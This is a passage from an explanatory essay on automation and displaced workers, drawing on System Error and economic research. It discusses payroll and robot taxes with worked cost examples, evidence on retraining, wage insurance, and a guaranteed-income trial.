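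Agency is therefore a reason for automation as well as against it. A woman who spends a day every week washing clothes by hand could choose how to spend that day if she had a washing machine. More automation may well mean more freedom, especially for poor households. Nozick's argument is most persuasive when applied to people who already have enough to live on and some control over how they spend their time.

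### Laundry, scans and care

The idea of the result machine can help people decide which tasks to keep. They can ask who would lose something if a perfect result arrived without anyone having done the work.

Almost nobody loses anything of value when machines do the laundry. Automating the reading of medical scans affects patients and radiologists differently. A patient wants a correct reading and loses nothing if software provides it. A radiologist may lose work that she finds absorbing, but her fulfillment can't justify a higher risk of missed cancers. If the software is reliably better, she has a claim to compensation or to other satisfying work, but not to keep reading scans. A hospital might still want doctors to read some scans so that someone can tell when the software is wrong, but the reason would be safety rather than the doctors' fulfillment.

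Caring for a relative is different because who does it can be part of the result. A father whose daughter brings him lunch wants her company too, so a robot that brought a perfect lunch would not replace her. Inside Story reports that for carers, talk of productivity can seem like a category error. But care also includes lifting, cleaning and broken nights, and a daughter with a mechanical hoist may have more patience for conversation. Some people would also rather have a machine than their own child help them in the bathroom. The test therefore applies better to separate tasks than to care as a whole.

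Reich and colleagues ask whether anything should be beyond the reach of automation, but neither their joint summary nor the excerpt in TIME offers a test for deciding this. They call for clarity about which values people want AI to promote, and they look to democracy to settle conflicts between those values. In their slides, Reich and Sahami likewise tell students that competing values "must be weighed against one another", then ask who should weigh them and how. Reich explains this approach in the Stanford HAI interview by saying that citizens disagree about how best to live, and that democracy is a fair way to referee their disagreements rather than a way to optimize an outcome.

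That is a reasonable way to decide who makes the rules, but voters still have to work out what to vote for, and some decisions never come to a vote. A legislature can require a doctor to read every mammogram, but it can't sensibly decide who should write a birthday message to someone's mother. If Frischmann and Selinger are right about creep, people could lose a good deal of agency through such small choices.

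## What the authors propose for workers

Automating a task can make a country richer overall while making the workers who did it poorer. Suppose an insurer replaces 100 call center agents, who earn $50,000 each, with software that costs $1 million a year. The insurer saves $4 million a year, which its owners and customers share. If all the agents find other jobs at $40,000, each loses $10,000 a year, or $1 million in total. The country is still $3 million a year better off, because callers get the same service and the agents now produce something else as well.

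The economist Nicholas Kaldor, writing about tariffs in 1939, argued that a government could tax the people who gain from such a change and compensate the losers, so that nobody ended up worse off. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, describes how American governments tried to do this and mostly failed. Until someone compensates them, displaced workers bear the adjustment costs, which are usually higher than in the example, where everyone finds a new job immediately. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, point out that these workers move into new work slowly and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime.

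In their joint summary, Reich and colleagues call for "mitigating the uneven impacts" of AI, because they want it to benefit everyone and fear it will widen the gap between rich and poor. They state that aim without reservation but are less definite about most of the ways to achieve it.

### Taxes on workers and machines

The most concrete proposal is the change in tax incentives that Reich described in the Stanford HAI interview. He mentioned it as one option alongside antitrust action and gave no rates.

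For example, an American firm can pay a worker $50,000 a year or rent an equally productive machine for $52,000. Without taxes, it would keep the worker, but the employer's payroll tax of 7.65% raises her cost by $3,825 to $53,825. The firm therefore saves $1,825 by renting the machine, even though the machine costs $2,000 more than her wage. The government loses the payroll tax.

This assumes her wage would be $50,000 with or without the tax. Many economists think employers pass most of the payroll tax on to workers as lower pay. If they are right, abolishing the tax would eventually push her wage toward $53,825, and the firm would still choose the machine.

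In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the US effectively taxes labor at 25.5–33.5% after deductions. They estimated the equivalent tax on equipment and software at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

About half of that fall came from more generous rules on depreciation, which determine how soon a company can deduct the price of a machine from its taxable profit. Ordinarily, a company that buys a $100,000 machine with a ten-year tax life deducts $10,000 in the first year. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, that saves it $2,100 in the first year and the rest later. If it can deduct the full price at once, it saves $21,000 in the first year. The 2017 reform allowed this through 2022, and then the allowance began to shrink. Congress permanently restored the full deduction in July 2025 in the One Big Beautiful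 Bill Act, so the tax advantage for equipment in 2026 is probably close to what Acemoglu and colleagues measured.

They estimate that the best system would tax labor at about 18% and capital at about 27%, and would raise employment by 4%. The gain in overall welfare would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% of consumption. The tasks affected are mostly cases of what they call "so-so automation", where, as in the example, the machine displaces a worker but saves hardly any money.

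The Tax Foundation objects that this account leaves out the useful work that people such as supermarket cashiers could do once self-checkout machines freed them. The objection holds if they find such work quickly, but adjustment costs arise because many people don't. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) argued that a similar MIT proposal to tax machinery more heavily would significantly lower wage growth.

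Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by other economists that complicates their argument. It compared US counties that were more and less exposed to the faster deductions. Employment rose by 2% in the more exposed counties relative to the others, and wages did not change. A tax break for machines therefore seems to have created jobs there, although some may have been drawn from other counties. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that cutting taxes on labor would have raised employment much more. Cutting those taxes is also the safer way to carry out Reich's proposal, which is worded loosely enough to allow either that or higher taxes on machines.

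### The robot tax

A passage in Reich and colleagues' book, which Will Byrnes quotes in his Goodreads review, includes Bill Gates's argument for taxing robots. A factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security tax on it, so if a robot takes over the job, "you'd think we'd tax the robot at a similar level". The quotation comes from an interview that Delaney (2017) published in *Bill Gates*. Gates wanted to replace the lost income tax, slow automation somewhat while governments worked out how to help the places it hit hardest, and pay for more people to look after the elderly and teach smaller classes.

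The authors quote Gates and evidently discuss robot taxes, but that isn't good evidence that they support the idea. An unofficial summary of the chapter by Reich and colleagues lists "robot taxes" as one way of rethinking corporate responsibility, but neither their joint summary nor Reich's interview mentions them.

The most common objection is that a tax on machines makes a country less productive. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles accept this in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017, revised 2020), but find that a small, temporary tax is still worthwhile. In their model, robots replace people in routine occupations and make other workers more productive. People choose an occupation when they are young and can't change it later. The government wants to support those who are stuck in routine jobs, but it can see only what people earn. If it is generous to everyone who earns $40,000, a consultant who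 could earn $160,000 might work a quarter of the hours and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the gap between the consultant's hourly pay and the routine worker's, so the consultant has less reason to cut her hours and the government can be more generous to routine workers.

The best tax in this model is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. By then the workers who chose their occupations before robots became cheap have retired, and the tax falls to zero. Governments would be tempted to keep it, because there would always be some routine workers to help, but young people who expected that help would have less reason to learn other skills. Guerreiro and colleagues don't accept Gates's argument about lost revenue, because automation in their model raises output and total tax revenue.

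In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning relied less on assumptions about what robots do and more on evidence about wages. One study they drew on found that each additional robot per 1,000 American workers between 1990 and 2007 lowered wages by about 0.4%. Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* that they put the best tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The best tax might fall as robots spread, because each new robot would add less to inequality. Werning says people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". If a government taxed Gates's robot as heavily as Acemoglu and colleagues think it taxes labor, the bill would be at least $12,750 a year.

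Acemoglu and colleagues favor a higher rate than the other two teams. They calculate that if no other tax could change, the best tax on automation would be 10.15%. The table applies all these rates to the $52,000 machine, which competes with a worker who costs $53,825.

| Tax on the machine | Machine's cost | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| None | $52,000 | Machine |
| 1% (Costinot and Werning's lowest rate) | $52,520 | Machine |
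| 3% (Guerreiro and colleagues, second decade) | $53,560 | Machine |
| 3.7% (Costinot and Werning's highest rate) | $53,924 | Worker |
| 7% (Guerreiro and colleagues, first decade) | $55,640 | Worker |
| 10.15% (Acemoglu and colleagues) | $57,278 | Worker |

Taxes of this size would stop only automation that is barely profitable, so the country would lose little productivity. For the same reason, they would do little for workers who compete with a much cheaper machine. If the machine in this example cost $30,000, none of these taxes would save the job.

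The other common objection is that nobody can define a robot. Gates ran into this problem when he brought up self-ordering in restaurants and asked, "what do you call that?" AI makes it worse, because an insurer may use one software subscription to answer customers' calls, draft letters and help its programmers, and only some of this replaces workers. Guerreiro and colleagues don't answer the objection, because they assume that the government can observe robot purchases. Reich's proposal largely avoids it, because a government can change payroll taxes and depreciation rules without deciding what counts as a robot.

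Guerreiro and colleagues' case for the tax, like Costinot and Werning's, depends on robots widening the gap between high and low earners. If AI mainly lowers the pay of lawyers and programmers, a tax that protected them could make incomes less equal. Acemoglu and colleagues' case doesn't depend on this, because their main aim is to raise employment.

### Reskilling

Reskilling is the proposal the authors support most clearly. They write that preparing for smarter machines means "developing broader educational opportunities to reskill the workforce". Training helps when employers have vacancies that a displaced worker could fill with different skills, but it can't create vacancies or cover living costs while someone is studying.

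The best evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program that gave training and longer unemployment benefits to people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Comparing people who got this help with people who didn't could be misleading, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, dealt with this by looking at the investigators who decided whether to approve each case. Some were more lenient than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random, so workers with similar cases could get different decisions largely by luck.

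In the 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman used census data on 300,000 workers and found that approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by $50,000. Approved workers were more likely to have a job and earned more. In the worst-hit regions, they were more likely to change industry and to move somewhere with better opportunities. Hyman attributes the lasting gains to the training rather than the benefits, but the annual gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years.

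That is a large benefit for someone who has lost a job, though it isn't a permanent fix. Some of the benefit may also have depended on having somewhere better to move to. If AI reduces demand for the same occupation everywhere, moving would help less.

Mathematica, a research company, ran a randomized evaluation of two other federal programs and found less encouraging results for training. Intensive help from staff raised participants' earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 over 30 months, but funding for training brought no clear gain in that time. This is compatible with the more encouraging result, since people earn less while they study and 30 months may be too short for the training to pay off.

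Trade Adjustment Assistance failed to reach many of the people it was for, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. Panelists at a Hoover Institution discussion of AI and work called the existing training systems too slow, fragmented and disconnected from what employers do. Programs for displaced workers would also miss many of the young people in the 2026 employment studies, because employers hired fewer of them and people who were never hired can't show that they lost a job.

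### What a safety net can cover

The authors' joint summary calls in general terms for reducing uneven impacts, but it doesn't specifically mention a safety net to support people who lose income, whether or not they retrain. The unofficial summary of their chapter lists unemployment benefits and health care among the things that automation makes necessary. This suggests that the authors favor both, but it doesn't show how much they would spend.

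Most of what displaced workers lose comes from taking lower-paid jobs afterward, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and unemployment insurance doesn't cover that loss. Suppose a call center agent who earned $50,000 a year is out of work for six months and then, as many former agents might, spends ten years in a job that pays $40,000. She loses $25,000 while unemployed and $100,000 after that. Unemployment insurance replaces only part of the $25,000.

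Wage insurance is meant to cover the larger loss, which is lower pay in a new job. Under a 2002 law, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid workers aged 50 and over up to $10,000 toward the difference between their old and new wages. The maximum would have covered a tenth of this agent's loss. Health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job would also help, because Americans who lose their jobs often lose their insurance too.

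### Universal basic income

In their joint summary, the authors mention universal basic income only when they ask about the next 50 years. They don't say they want one, and asking about 2071 doesn't commit them to supporting one now.

The most relevant American evidence comes from a trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, and the project grew out of co-founder Sam Altman's view that people may need some kind of basic income if AI takes over their work.

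Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report the results of a trial that randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. Participants were between 21 and 40, lived in Texas or Illinois, and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

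People who received the payments worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labor market participation rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners also worked less. For each dollar of payments, the household's other income fell by 28 cents, leaving the household 72 cents better off.

Recipients of the money spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of their jobs and no significant effect on education overall. Reported well-being rose in the first year but returned to the level of the comparison group, which fits the view that money doesn't by itself supply a purpose. Still, people on low incomes chose to buy some free time, which is hard to call a failure unless the aim was to make them work more.

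We can learn much less from the trial about a world where AI has taken most of the jobs. Participants knew the money would stop after three years, so they had good reason not to give up a career. Wages for low-paid workers were also rising fast at the time. The trial measured how much people cut back when they could work, but in an economy short of jobs, the problem would be that people who wanted work couldn't find it. If some people chose shorter hours, that might even help by leaving more work for others.

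A thousand people are also too few to affect wages, rents or prices. Vivalt and colleagues say more research is needed on what would happen if a government ran such a program at scale. The trial involved no new taxes, but a government would have to pay for its program. Giving every American adult $12,000 a year would cost more than $3 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits.

The book *Automation Anxiety* rejects basic income as a "magic bullet". According to the publisher's description posted by Zeringue, it proposes a mix of measures to conserve, create and spread work, so that people have decent incomes and more free time but still have jobs. These measures fit Sahami and his co-authors' concern with what people value about their own labor better than a basic income would.

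### Reviewers on the remedies

Several reviewers thought *System Error* much better on problems than on solutions. Swisher, in *What went wrong with Big Tech*, a review first published in The New York Times, complained that the authors gave solutions "only one short chapter", which read like a checklist and was "far too light". Swisher was criticizing the book as a whole and did not discuss its proposals for workers. *Reboot Required*, a review in the Washington Free Beacon, called the sections on automation and algorithmic bias decent overviews in which the authors "struggle to outline clear policy proposals", but its example was about how to define fairness in algorithms, not about work.

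The complaint also seems to apply to work, at least in the authors' public statements. Reich mentioned a tax incentive but gave no rate. The three call for reskilling without saying who should pay for it or how long a displaced driver could study. Few others had done much better by 2026. Brookings (2026), a think tank, described the many American proposals on AI and work as "a soup, not a plan".

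Details can decide whether a program helps anyone, though the authors could answer that a book for the general public should settle the aims and leave the details to legislators. President Kennedy's original version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress passed in 1962, promised displaced workers up to 75% of their previous wage for a year. As Leibenluft recounts, Congress had tightened the wording on who qualified, and the commission in charge interpreted it even more strictly. In more than six years, the commission received 26 applications and approved none.
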